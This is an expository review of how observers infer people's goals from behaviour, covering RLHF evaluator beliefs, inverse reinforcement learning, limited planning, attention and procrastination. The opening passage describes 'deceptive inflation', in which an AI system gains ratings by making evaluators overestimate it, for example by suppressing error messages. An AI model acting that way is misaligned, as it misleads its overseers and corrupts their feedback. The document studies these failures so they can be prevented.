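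Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the system earns better ratings by making evaluators overestimate it more. They also define a second failure, overjustification, in which the system gives up real value to stop evaluators underestimating it. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting proving how much work she did last week and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that a policy that earns the best ratings must show at least one of these failures if the same events always look the same to the evaluator and the truly best policy doesn't earn the best ratings.

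Even if the observer knows exactly what the evaluator believes after each log, her choices may not be enough to determine what she wants. In the software example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If she thinks the two cases equally likely and values the log at 4, the outcomes could be worth 4 each, or 8 and 0, or 0 and 8. The observer can infer only the average from her feedback, just as only a product could be inferred from the drink-seeker's trips. An AI system trained on the wrong pair of values could learn to suppress messages even though the observer had modelled her beliefs correctly.

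In four small simulated cases, Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that used the evaluator's true beliefs. The version with beliefs found the best policy in three cases and the standard method in none. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case was still ambiguous in theory. They also proved that when no such ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But they conceded that real people don't hold a probability for every possible sequence of events.

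Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suppose that an evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early RLHF experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought that a hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, and they rewarded the wrong behaviour. If an observer trying to infer an evaluator's goals knows what she thought she saw, he can conclude that she approved of grasping. But he can't tell how much she values each of two features if they always occur together in what she believes she saw and can occur separately in reality. Lang and Forré show that the observer doesn't need to reproduce her features exactly and can use a different set if it can represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that hers allow, and if it leaves no ambiguity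 of its own. They propose building such a set from a large pretrained AI model, but they haven't tested this.

Errors in inferred beliefs also accumulate over time. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learning system that can't see the true state, which may include a user's beliefs and intentions, and has to estimate it with an imperfect model. The model adds some error at every step, while new observations and changes in the situation reduce the effect of old errors. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected error after t steps is at most (1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α) times a bound on the error added at each step, where α is below 1 and is smaller when old errors fade faster. The total never exceeds twice the one-step bound when α = 0.5, or ten times when α = 0.9. Having people make more comparisons shrinks only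 part of the paper's bound on the error in the inferred reward function, because the part caused by the imperfect model remains.

An evaluator's preferences also depend on what they expect to happen. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road well away from it. An evaluator who expects the car to drive perfectly prefers the short road, while one who expects mistakes prefers the long one. Both may want to arrive quickly and safely, but an observer who assumes that evaluators always expect perfect driving would infer that the second prefers long journeys for their own sake.

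In a human study, Dandekar and colleagues found that simple prompts about an agent's abilities changed people's beliefs about it and significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. They therefore suggest bringing evaluators' beliefs closer to what the agent can do, whereas Lang and Forré would model the beliefs as they are. In Dandekar and colleagues' simulations, the best policies typically came from evaluators whose beliefs were closest to an ideal based on what training could achieve, and evaluators who assumed a perfect agent often produced worse results. Informing people first avoids having to guess what they believed, but someone who knows the truth has to reach them before they choose, so it can't help with choices already made.

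## Long-term plans the record does not show

An observer who knows exactly what a person believes can still mistake her goal, because the record may end before she reaches it or omit something she is responding to. This can happen even if she plans perfectly and the observer has the right model of how she plans. (People who only plan a few steps ahead raise a different problem.)

### Records that end too soon

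Suppose a street camera shows a woman walking three blocks along a road and then leaving the picture. The road forks just beyond the camera's view, and there are six shops past the fork. She has to walk these three blocks to reach any of them, so an observer who thought the six shops equally likely before watching her will still think so afterwards. A year of the same footage won't change that. With a camera one block further on, the observer could see which way she turns and rule out the shops on the other side of the fork.

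*Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2018) offers a partial remedy for engineers who infer the goals of control systems. An optimal controller weighs the immediate cost of each movement against its effect on later costs, so each observed step provides an equation. The method adds unknowns to represent everything that happens after the record stops, and solves for them together with the weights on the different costs.

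In a simulated run of 100 steps, the method recovered three weights from about 20 observed steps, wherever the record began. Methods that ignored the future needed about 25 steps if the record began at step 1 and 60 if it began at step 3. With later starts, they converged to wrong weights, including one with the wrong sign, until the record reached the end of the run.

This worked because the simulated system was trading all three costs against each other as it moved. A student who does exercises every evening reveals much less about her reasons, since she could be preparing for any of several exams or keeping a promise to her mother. An observer who allows for a future that the record doesn't show might infer that something valuable lies ahead, but not what it is.

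*Learning Objective Functions Incrementally by Inverse Optimal Control* (2020) combines several segments of behaviour that may each be too short to determine the goal alone. This would help with the woman on the road if another camera recorded her past the fork, but not if every segment came from the same three blocks.

### Missing features

A record can cover a whole plan but omit information needed to understand it. For example, a player in a game might start in the middle of a room, fetch a key from the left-hand corner, and use it to open a chest in the right-hand corner. She values only the chest. If the record includes her position but not whether she has the key, she seems to go left from the middle of the room one time and right another time for no reason. An observer who assumes that her choices depend only on her position may conclude that she likes both corners. An assistant acting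 on this conclusion might take her to the left-hand corner when she already has the key.

Watching more games like this would only confirm that she visits both corners. Once the observer includes in the state whether she is holding the key, a single reward at the chest explains everything she does.

Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* gives an example in which people prefer cold drinks on warm days but the data do not include the temperature. The model may then attribute the preference to something correlated with temperature, such as how much the shop advertises. It may also treat the variation as noise and underestimate how much people care which drink they get.

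Jin and colleagues' method needs a list of candidate features that includes all the relevant ones. If the list is incomplete, a long enough record will usually produce equations with no exact solution, which can alert the observer that a feature is missing. Most observers get no such warning, but random errors in a real person's behaviour would also leave the equations without an exact solution. Listing every feature anyone can think of lengthens the record needed, and several combinations of features may then explain the same behaviour.

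### Snapshots of many people

Economists distinguish *panel data*, which follow the same people over time, from *repeated cross-sections*, which sample different people each time. Steinhardt and Evans expect observers to have far more brief records of many people than long records of any one person, because internet services record huge numbers of users but seldom track anyone exhaustively.

Suppose a snapshot of 100 students shows 99 doing exercises and one sitting an exam. All 100 could be following the same plan, with the one student further along. Or 99 could enjoy exercises while one enjoys exams. A second snapshot of 100 other students, with the same proportions, would fit both explanations equally well. Following one student until her exam would help to show which explanation is right.

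Election polls show how snapshots can mislead. In the 2012 US presidential campaign, Barack Obama led Mitt Romney by 51% to 42% in a September Pew poll, and the two were level at 46% after their first debate, which seemed to have changed people's minds. But Gelman, Goel and colleagues point out in *The Mythical Swing Voter* that the share of respondents who remembered voting for Obama in 2008 also fell, from 47% to 42%. Either people's memories shifted along with their intentions or different people answered, and the two polls are not enough to tell which.

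Gelman and colleagues therefore used a panel of 83,283 Xbox users who had answered at least once before the debate. They found that Democrats became less willing to take part afterwards, and that this change in who answered caused most of the apparent swing. A study website could mislead an observer in the same way. If students who lose interest stop logging in, the remaining users will look keener, even if none of them has changed.

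Polls taken at separate times can also hide changes in people's preferences. The University of Virginia's Center for Politics describes a 2008 election survey that followed the same voters from June to November. In that time, 9% of John McCain's supporters switched to Obama and 7% of Obama's switched to McCain. Two separate polls would have shown almost no change because the switches nearly cancelled out.

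Researchers can recover some individual history from cross-sections. *Pseudo panels and repeated cross-sections* (Verbeek, 2007) describes how economists group people by something that doesn't change, such as year of birth, and follow the group's average as if it were one person. If everyone who enrolled in the same September did exercises until May and sat exams in June, the averages would suggest a plan. Verbeek warns that such methods typically need strong conditions that are often hard to test, but notes that cross-sections are larger than most panels and suffer less from people dropping out.

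An online service may record one person's behaviour for years and still systematically miss the goal behind it. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who reads course notes and Wikipedia online most days. The service records all of this reading, but is less likely to record the final exam or the internship she gets because of it.

### Ninety-nine dull days

Suppose now that the record is complete. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model that includes her plan could be right every day, but it beats the simple model only if it is wrong on fewer than one day in a hundred. If it fails to predict when she takes a day off, for instance, it could be less accurate than a model that has her goal completely wrong.

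How serious this is depends on how the observer scores the predictions. Counting correct days ignores the probabilities each model assigned. The log-score adds up the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each thing she did, so a perfect model scores 0 and a wrong prediction made with high probability lowers the score sharply. If the simple model assigns boring work a probability of 99% every day, it scores about −1.0 over the first 99 days and −4.6 on the last, when she does something else, for a total of −5.6. The model with the plan beats this if it assigns each of her choices a probability of more than about 94.6%.

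It beats the simple model even without the date. If it assumes only that she will work every day until she reaches the goal, and that she is equally likely to reach it on any of the 100 days, it gives her actual history a probability of 1 in 100 and scores −4.6.

A longer plan makes the test harder. With 999 dull days before the goal, the simple model can raise its daily probability of boring work to 99.9%. Its log-score is then −7.9, and to beat it, the model with the plan has to assign an average probability of more than 99.2% to what she actually does each day. If we scored the models by counting correct days instead, it would have to be right more than 99.9% of the time. The log-score reduces the problem at both lengths but doesn't remove it. If the record stops on day 99, no scoring rule helps, because a model that is certain she will do boring work every day then has a perfect score.

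Steinhardt and Evans suggest a different test, which is to offer her a short-cut to the goal. The simple model predicts that she will carry on with the boring task, while the model with the plan predicts that she will take the short-cut. If the models give the short-cut probabilities of 1% and 90%, seeing her take it once multiplies the odds in favour of the plan by 90. Steinhardt argues more generally for judging models by how well they predict behaviour in a wide range of situations, including ones that haven't happened. He concedes that it is less clear how to train a model this way, since we usually don't observe what would have happened. Steinhardt and Evans also suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward function and concentrating on getting those right.

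### Whether the details give her away

One objection is that real behaviour includes much more detail than whether someone does a boring task. Someone studying for an exam will probably choose the chapters on the syllabus and practise her weak subjects, while someone who just likes exercises has less reason to. Steinhardt and Evans accept that a model with the right goal might use such details to make better predictions, and that the log-score would reward it.

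The gain in predictive score may be small, though. Suppose that each evening she chooses between a chapter on the syllabus and one that isn't, and picks the syllabus chapter 60% of the time. Over 99 evenings, a model that uses the exam to predict this rate gains about 2 points of log-score on average over one that predicts an even split. A model that has only learned from earlier records that she likes those chapters gains the same 2 points without representing the exam. The two models' scores would differ if the syllabus changed and she switched chapters the next day.

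Steinhardt and Evans's own reply was an analogy with language modelling in 2017. Linguists hold that sentences have a tree structure, with phrases nested inside other phrases. Yet the models that best predicted the next word essentially treated language as a chain, in which each word depends on the words just before it, and models built around trees did worse. Steinhardt and Evans thought that the tree structure might matter in too few cases to affect the average score, and that plans might matter just as rarely when predicting what people do next.

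Later language models have weakened this comparison. Today's models take in thousands of words of context and predict text far better than the short-chain models did, so long-range structure evidently improves the score. They learned whatever helped them predict from enormous amounts of text, without their designers building in the linguists' trees. By analogy, a large enough model trained on enough behaviour would probably learn that evenings of exercises tend to end in exams. But it need not contain anything that an observer could identify as the student's reward function, so he might still not know her goal, even with better predictions.

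### The horizon the observer assumes

An observer with a full record can still miss a plan by assuming that the person doesn't look far ahead. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that many IRL methods make this assumption implicitly, because their formula makes the probability of an action depend only on its immediate reward. If a student chooses exercises over leisure on 99% of evenings, such a formula (with β = 1) gives exercises an immediate reward 4.6 higher than leisure, which implies that she enjoys them more, even if she does them for a later benefit.

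Assuming the wrong discount factor can cause similar errors. Suppose a student accepts an unpleasant evening, which she values at −6, for a reward of 10 the next day. If her true discount factor is 0.9, the reward is worth 9 to her in advance, which outweighs the unpleasantness. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.5 calculates that the reward is worth only 5 in advance, and has to conclude either that she valued the evening above −6 or that the reward was above 10. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) proves that when the assumed discount factors are wrong, the reward functions that reproduce the behaviour may not include the true one. It recommends inferring the factors instead of fixing them arbitrarily.

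However, *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that assuming a shorter horizon than the true one often gives better results when there are few demonstrations. A shorter horizon allows fewer possible policies, so the method is less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. The paper judges a reward function by how closely the resulting policy's performance matches the expert's. This test suits imitation, but a reward function could pass it while rewarding the steps towards a goal as if they were the goal itself.

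### What a complete policy would leave open

Rohin Shah, introducing Steinhardt and Evans's essay, notes that short records would not be a problem if the observer had the person's entire policy. The observer would then know which way the woman turns at the fork and what the student does on the day of her exam. He might still not know about the key, because a policy that depends only on position would show the player going both ways from the middle of the room.

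The observer also couldn't always tell whether a person values a step for itself or for what follows. Suppose a student's last exercise guarantees that she qualifies the next day, and her discount factor is 0.9. She would make the same choices in every state whether the reward was 10 for qualifying or 9 for doing the last exercise, because a reward of 10 the next day is worth 9 today. Cao and colleagues prove that even a complete policy in one environment always leaves one number per state undetermined in this way. An environment with 10 states and 2 actions has 20 rewards, one for each action in each state. The policy fixes 10 of their 20 degrees of freedom and leaves the other 10 open, even if the observer has the right planner and discount factor.

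A short-cut would distinguish the two students, since only the one who wants to qualify has a reason to take it. A second student with the same reward function and a discount factor of 0.5 would also help distinguish them, since that student would value qualifying at 5 in advance but the last exercise still at 9. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or in many cases under two different discount factors, determines the reward function up to a constant. To compare two people this way, the observer has to know that they want the same things, and he can't learn that from snapshots of strangers.

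## Limited planning and limited attention

A student can work towards an exam months away because she knows roughly what each step involves, but a chess player with a minute to choose her move may not see the end of a forced sequence only five moves long. The chess player knows the rules, can see the whole board and wants to win, but she runs out of time to think.

### The trap on the fifth move

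Suppose a chess player's opponent offers her a pawn, and taking it will cost her a knight on the fifth move. If a pawn is worth 1 and a knight 3, taking the pawn is worth −2 compared with declining it. But she looks only four moves ahead, so she sees a free pawn. If she applies the Boltzmann formula to what she sees, with β = 2, she takes it 88% of the time.

An observer who puts the true values into the formula has two ways to explain this. If he keeps β at 2, he has to conclude that the whole exchange is worth +1 to her, which means she doesn't mind losing the knight. If he assumes that she does mind, the best he can do is set β to 0 and say she plays at random.

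Her play in other positions contradicts both explanations. When the same trap closes on the second move, she takes the pawn only 2% of the time. A player who didn't mind losing knights would take the pawn in both positions, and a random player would take it half the time in both. If the observer fits a single β to equal numbers of the two traps, he gets about 0.1 and predicts that she will take the pawn 45% of the time in each. A depth limit of four moves explains both results and predicts that she will fall for the next five-move trap and avoid a three-move one.

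Jacob, Gupta and Andreas describe the general problem with the Boltzmann formula in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023). In the formula, the probability of an action depends on its true value, but not on how hard that value is to work out.

A model of limited search has to include a rough estimate of how good the outcomes beyond its depth limit are. Chan and colleagues' version of short-sightedness gives no value to anything beyond that limit. A chess player who planned this way would have no reason to prefer any opening move, because checkmate is dozens of moves away. Real players judge the position they expect to reach, for instance by counting pieces.

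### Searching until the budget runs out

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who alternates between searching and acting. Each time she plans, there is a random limit on how many states she examines. She tends to examine states that seem to lie on a short route to her goal, judging each by the distance to it plus a rough guess of the distance left. When she reaches the limit, she heads for the last state she picked. She plans again when she gets there, or earlier if something unexpected happens.

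Limited planning explains failures as well as detours. In one example, a player wants a blue gem behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. She uses her first key on a door that brings her closer to the gem, without realising that she needed to collect two other keys first. She can no longer reach the gem, but her path still shows that she wanted it.

To infer the goal, the observer needs a description of the environment, a list of possible goals and a record of the states she passes through. The method starts with several guesses, each pairing a goal with the beginning of a plan. After each move, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted that move, and it extends a guessed plan only when the plan runs out. It can also drop unlikely guesses and bring back goals it dropped too early.

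Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this with Bayesian IRL using a Boltzmann planner. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the recorded behaviour. The last column is for a version of the Boltzmann method that was given the full paths in advance so that it could focus its computation on the relevant states.

| Task | Possible goals | Limited search | Boltzmann | Boltzmann, paths known in advance |
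|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary Boltzmann method did no better than chance in two of the larger tasks because its calculations never converged. When the paths were known in advance, the Boltzmann method beat the limited-search method in all four tasks. So these results mainly show that the limited-search method saves computation, and provide little evidence about whether it describes people better. The simulated mistakes also came from the same kind of limited planner that the method assumes.

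A more relevant test compared both methods with human judgement. Eight people watched ten paths through the maze of doors and keys, six of them inefficient or failed, and judged which gem the player wanted. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the limited-search method's and 0.51 with the Boltzmann method's. On one path, the player doubled back for a second key, which she needed only for the blue gem. The Boltzmann method still rated the yellow gem as her probable goal, because it treats undoing a previous step as a fairly likely random error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested their method on paths from five human players. After three quarters of each path, it ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in the spelling task.

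*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) uses a later version of this planner, in which the person improves her plan a little at every step and applies the Boltzmann formula to her current estimates instead of the true values. The method also proposes new goals as she acts. In the spelling task, it can propose "pink" once the letter i is placed on n.

### Inferring how much she searched

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set the searcher's persistence in advance. Jacob and colleagues infer it together with the reward function. If b is the search budget, the probability of an action is

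P(a | s) = Σ P(b) × P(a | s, R, b)

where the sum runs over the possible budgets. The method looks for the reward function and the distribution of budgets that make the recorded actions most probable. This is cheap for any search that improves step by step, because searching 20 moves deep produces the answers for every shallower depth along the way.

For example, a person may prefer an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. If the route to the orange star becomes harder to work out but no longer in distance, she may go to the blue star instead. A Boltzmann model with correct values can't explain the switch. An assistant that knew how much planning she can do could give her a hint about her first move.

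Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people who searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead for a way out of a maze with five exits. It recovered these depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the simulated people's next moves. A Boltzmann model predicted 20% and showed no significant difference between the five depths. Jacob and colleagues suspect that their method's remaining errors came from the inferred rewards, which would mean that it got what people wanted partly wrong even with the right planner and nearly the right depths.

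They also applied it to chess games from the website Lichess. They trained a program on about six million moves to estimate which moves people usually play and how good different positions are. They then fitted the search budgets to a second set of about 74,000 moves, labelled with the players' ratings and the time limits. The resulting model predicted 44.17% of moves, compared with 43.77% for an existing method that adjusts how far players depart from their habitual moves, and 42.06% for a model with no search.

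That is a small gain, but the inferred budgets are plausible, since they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. In a game where one person describes a colour so that another can pick it out of three, the method also inferred that the weakest pairs simply named the colour, while stronger speakers sometimes considered how the listener would interpret the name. It predicted the colour about as well as the Boltzmann version did.

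The chess experiment assumes that everyone is trying to win, so it doesn't test whether the method can discover what someone wants. If a father let his daughter win, the method would treat him as a player with a small planning budget.

### Leaving things out of the picture

A person can also save effort by planning with fewer details. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who picks a set of objects to attend to and then plans perfectly as though nothing else were there. The probability that she uses a particular simplified picture C is

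P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + Σ λᵢnᵢ)

V(C) is the reward she would really get by acting on that picture, |C| is the number of objects in it, nᵢ is the number of objects of type i, and λᵢ is her bias towards noticing that type.

Suppose noticing a patch of ice on an open road would improve a driver's expected reward by 5. Subtracting 1 for the effort of noticing leaves 4, so without any bias she notices the ice 98% of the time. If she learned to drive in southern California and has a bias of −10 against noticing ice, the total falls to −6 and she notices it 0.2% of the time. If the ice is beside parked cars, noticing it is worth 40 and the total is 29 even with the bias, so she almost always notices and avoids it, even though she drives over the harmless patch on the open road.

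To infer her biases, an observer considers every possible picture, calculates how probable her driving would be if she had used it, and weights the results by P(C). He then chooses the biases that make her driving most probable. Banerjee and colleagues tried this on 1,000 simulated drivers, with 125 short drives each. They recovered biases about ice and traffic cones much better than biases about parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers nearly always attend to one in their way, whatever their bias.

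They also checked whether a standard IRL method could explain the same behaviour with an unusual reward function. They gave the method the true rewards and let it add rewards for driving on ice and adjust the noise and the discount factor, but it still fitted the behaviour badly. The simulated driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted driver mostly crossed the first and sometimes failed to reach her destination. An extra reward can make a driver want to drive on ice without making her expect to drive straight across it. This differs from loss aversion, where some reward function always reproduces the behaviour exactly. Here the observer could learn from the poor fit that his model of the driver is wrong.

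A more realistic test used 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. About 12 minutes of driving each was enough to recover three biases in which moving vehicles the drivers noticed. But the method was given the true rewards throughout, and all the biased drivers were simulated. Each driver also kept the same mental picture of the scene for the whole drive, whereas a real driver who had overlooked ice would probably notice it after her first skid.

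### When the observer uses different concepts

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, use the same idea to infer what people want when their concepts differ from the observer's. For example, a woman who doesn't distinguish the bike lane from the pavement may stand in the bike lane while waiting to cross a road. An observer who assumes she knows what a bike lane is might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

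In their main example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach by cutting through an unlocked building, but she treats every building as a solid obstacle, so she goes to the restaurant. The observer can allow for this by inferring her reward function R and her simplified picture of how the world works, T̃, together:

P(R, T̃ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

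Rane and colleagues tested this with simulated people in three small mazes. In the hardest case, the person didn't realise that she could walk through certain light-coloured squares. In one maze she could reach her preferred goal without crossing them, and she did. In the other two she thought she couldn't reach it, so she settled for the other goal. Standard IRL confidently inferred the wrong preference because she had gone to the other goal twice and her preferred one only once. The joint method inferred the right preference because she believed she had a choice only in the first maze. Without that maze, her routes would have given no evidence of which goal she preferred.

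Rane and colleagues then showed the same routes to 100 people. In the hard case, 70% correctly inferred what the person wanted, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier cases. The average human answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint method and 0.757 with standard IRL, though each figure is based on only four cases. The instructions told participants that people might overlook the light squares, so the experiment shows that people can use this possibility once they know about it, but not that they would think of it themselves. Observers outside the laboratory get no such hint, and the researchers acknowledge that real situations have far more features that someone might overlook or group differently.

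### Foresight that changes from moment to moment

A single depth limit may not describe someone for long. A pedestrian may plan her whole route across an empty road but think only about the next step when a car approaches. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, allow for this by learning one reward function and several policies that pursue it. Each policy adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for everything later. A separate program then looks at each situation and assigns a probability to each depth:

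P(a | s) = Σ P(h | s) × P(a | s, h)

where h is the depth. The observer supplies only the recorded behaviour and a list of possible depths.

The data came from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars in a driving game. Kim and colleagues tested each model on held-back episodes, counting how often its most probable action matched the action the person took.

| Model | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
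|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL, with no depth limit | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One depth for everyone | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying people's actions, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting foresight vary within an episode improved predictions by 3 or 4 percentage points over keeping it fixed, so the improvement doesn't come only from having several policies. But a program that simply copied people made better predictions than either version.

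The new method also inferred much the same reward functions as the standard one. The average correlations between the two methods' reward functions were about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, close to the agreement between repeated runs of the same method. Either the standard method already had the rewards roughly right, or both methods share some other mistake. The experiment can't show which, because these people's true reward functions are unknown.

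The inferred depths need similar caution. More anxious participants seemed to vary their foresight less when crossing the road (correlation −0.30), but the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after controlling for their game scores. In the driving game, estimates of how much each person's foresight changed near another car agreed only weakly between training runs. Kim and colleagues call the inferred depth a proxy for foresight and suggest testing it by putting people under time pressure.

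### Short horizons and weak preferences

Someone who refuses to pay 1 today for a reward of 3 in five days may be looking only four days ahead or discounting the future by a factor of 0.7 per day, as in Chan and colleagues' models. Or she may value the reward at only a sixth of what the observer assumes. The observer can tell these explanations apart by changing the offer, but not by repeating it.

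| Explanation | 3 in five days | 3 tomorrow | 10 in five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks four days ahead | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| Discounts by 0.7 per day | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| Values the reward at a sixth | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |

Bringing the reward forward identifies the woman who doesn't much want it. Increasing the reward separates the other two, because no reward is large enough to tempt someone who never considers the fifth day. The second test works only if the observer knows that the larger reward is worth about three times as much to the woman being tested. Detecting hyperbolic discounting would require testing more delays.

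In chess, the difficulty of the search matters more than the delay. Suppose a player takes a pawn and, as a result, loses her knight on the fifth move. She may have missed the trap, she may not mind losing, or she may have seen the whole sequence and wrongly thought that she would get a strong attack in return for the knight. If a friend warns her that she will lose the knight, she will decline the pawn if she had missed the trap, but not if she doesn't mind losing. A position where she loses the knight on the second move and gets the same attack would help distinguish missing the trap from overrating the attack, since a player who overrates the attack would still take the pawn. How long she thinks before moving may also be evidence of how far she searched.

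Cao and colleagues' method of comparing people with different discount factors works only if the observer knows those factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* studies experts who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. With two experts in a small test problem, some reward function fitted the behaviour perfectly for every pair of discount factors the researchers tried, and about 40% of those reward functions did badly on new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted. Each extra expert adds more constraints than unknowns, as long as the observer knows the experts' complete policies.

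The experts still have to share the same goal. That assumption is safer for chess players in a tournament than for pedestrians, because the pedestrian who steps out first may be looking less far ahead or may want to cross sooner because they are late for work.

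## Procrastination, temptation and emotion

A person who knows all the facts and plans far ahead may still abandon her plan, because her ranking of the options changes as the moment to act approaches or as her mood changes. An observer who assumes her ranking is fixed will either treat some of her choices as noise or misread what she wants.

### Discounting that reverses plans

Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of a reward by 1 + k × delay, where k sets how steeply value falls. With k = 1 and the delay in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person takes $100 today instead. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so she plans to wait the extra day for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, she takes the $100. Chan and colleagues' version of the formula can't produce this switch. The psychiatrist George Ainslie writes that researchers have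 widely documented hyperbolic discounting in humans and other animals.

Exponential discounting, which uses a fixed discount factor, leaves the ranking of two rewards unchanged when both are postponed by a month. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that no other form of discounting has this property.

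If a person's ranking of her options is going to change, what she does now depends on whether she expects the change. A *naive* person assumes she will keep her present ranking, while a *sophisticated* person predicts the change correctly. In Evans and colleagues' model, the naive person predicts what she will do in three days by comparing the options as they look today. The sophisticated person compares them as they will look in three days.

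### Waiting until the last day

A student has four days to write an essay. The effort has a utility of −1 on the day she works, and the reward comes a day later. The reward is 2.4 if she works on day 0 and falls by 0.1 for each day she delays. With k = 1, on day 0 she values working that day at −1 + 2.4/2 = 0.20 and working the next day at −1/2 + 2.3/3 = 0.27. So she waits, and she does the same on the next two days.

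| Day | Value of working now | Value of working tomorrow | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.27 | Waits |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.23 | Waits |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Waits |
| 3 | 0.05 | Too late | Works |

This student is naive because each day she expects to work the next day. A sophisticated student would realise on day 0 that if she waited, she would keep waiting until day 3. On day 0, she values working on day 3 at only 0.17, so she works at once. A student who doesn't discount at all also works at once, so the observer can't tell the two apart from this behaviour.

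An optimal student would write the essay on day 0 or not at all, so an observer who assumes that the naive student is optimal will wrongly conclude from her first delay that the reward isn't worth the effort to her.

Allowing for random noise doesn't prevent this mistake. Suppose the observer uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 10 and no discounting, and considers starting rewards of 2.4 and 0.5 equally likely. His model predicts that on each of the first three days, a student with the larger reward would have a 27% chance of waiting, and one with the smaller reward would have a more than 99% chance. After three delays, he is 98% sure that the essay isn't worth the effort to her. An assistant that cancelled unwanted tasks would cancel this one on the last morning, just before she would have written it. If the observer sees her write the essay, he becomes 98% sure that she wanted the larger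 reward.

Steinhardt and Evans ran a longer version, in which the observer also had to infer how noisy the choices were. Their demonstrator, Alice, has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. The work lowers her utility by 1, and handing it in early is slightly better. In one model, she was optimal apart from noise; in the other, she could be either that or a hyperbolic discounter with an unknown k.

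After six days of delay, the first model assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. When she finished it on the last day, the model's average estimate of the reward rose only to about its starting value, because it now treated her behaviour over all nine days as very noisy. The second model never assigned a high probability to her not caring. Steinhardt and Evans say that a longer deadline would widen the gap between the models.

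The richer model doesn't determine the reward by itself, though. In the four-day case, if the observer knows that the student is naive and that k = 1, her choices imply an initial reward between 2.3 and 2.8. If k = 2, the same choices imply a reward between 3.3 and 4.85. The observer can conclude that she cares about the essay, but his estimate of how much she cares depends on how steeply he thinks she discounts.

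### Passing the doughnut shop

The temptation of something nearby works much like procrastination. Evans and colleagues describe a walker who skipped one doughnut shop, then stopped to eat at another branch on the shortest route to a vegetarian café. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she would have gone to the first branch, which was nearer.

Her detour shows roughly how much she values the café. Suppose a doughnut is worth 2 to her, k = 1, and each step counts as one unit of delay. At the start, the nearer branch is three steps away and the café is six, so she sets off for the café only if it is worth more than 3.5. At the second branch, the doughnut is in front of her and the café is two steps further on, so she gives in only if the café is worth less than 6. The café is therefore worth between 3.5 and 6 to her, which is more than the doughnut, but an observer who judged by what she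 ate would conclude that she preferred the doughnut.

A sophisticated walker with the same tastes avoids the second branch by taking a longer route to the café. Evans and colleagues also tested whether people would infer a preference that went against most of someone's choices. They showed 50 people three trips, in which the walker ate at the doughnut shop twice and took the long way to the café once. Their model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A model with constant preferences inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. Of the 50 people, 54% thought she preferred the café, with a reported margin of 7 percentage points. That is close to the model's figure but also compatible with an even split, so it is weak evidence that people allow for temptation in this way.

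### Waiting for an easier day

In Steinhardt and Evans's model, the work is equally hard every day. If the difficulty varies, Alice may have a good reason to wait, because writing might be easier tomorrow. As the deadline approaches, she has fewer chances left of an easy day, so she becomes more willing to start on a hard one. This makes her increasingly likely to start, even if she has no self-control problem.

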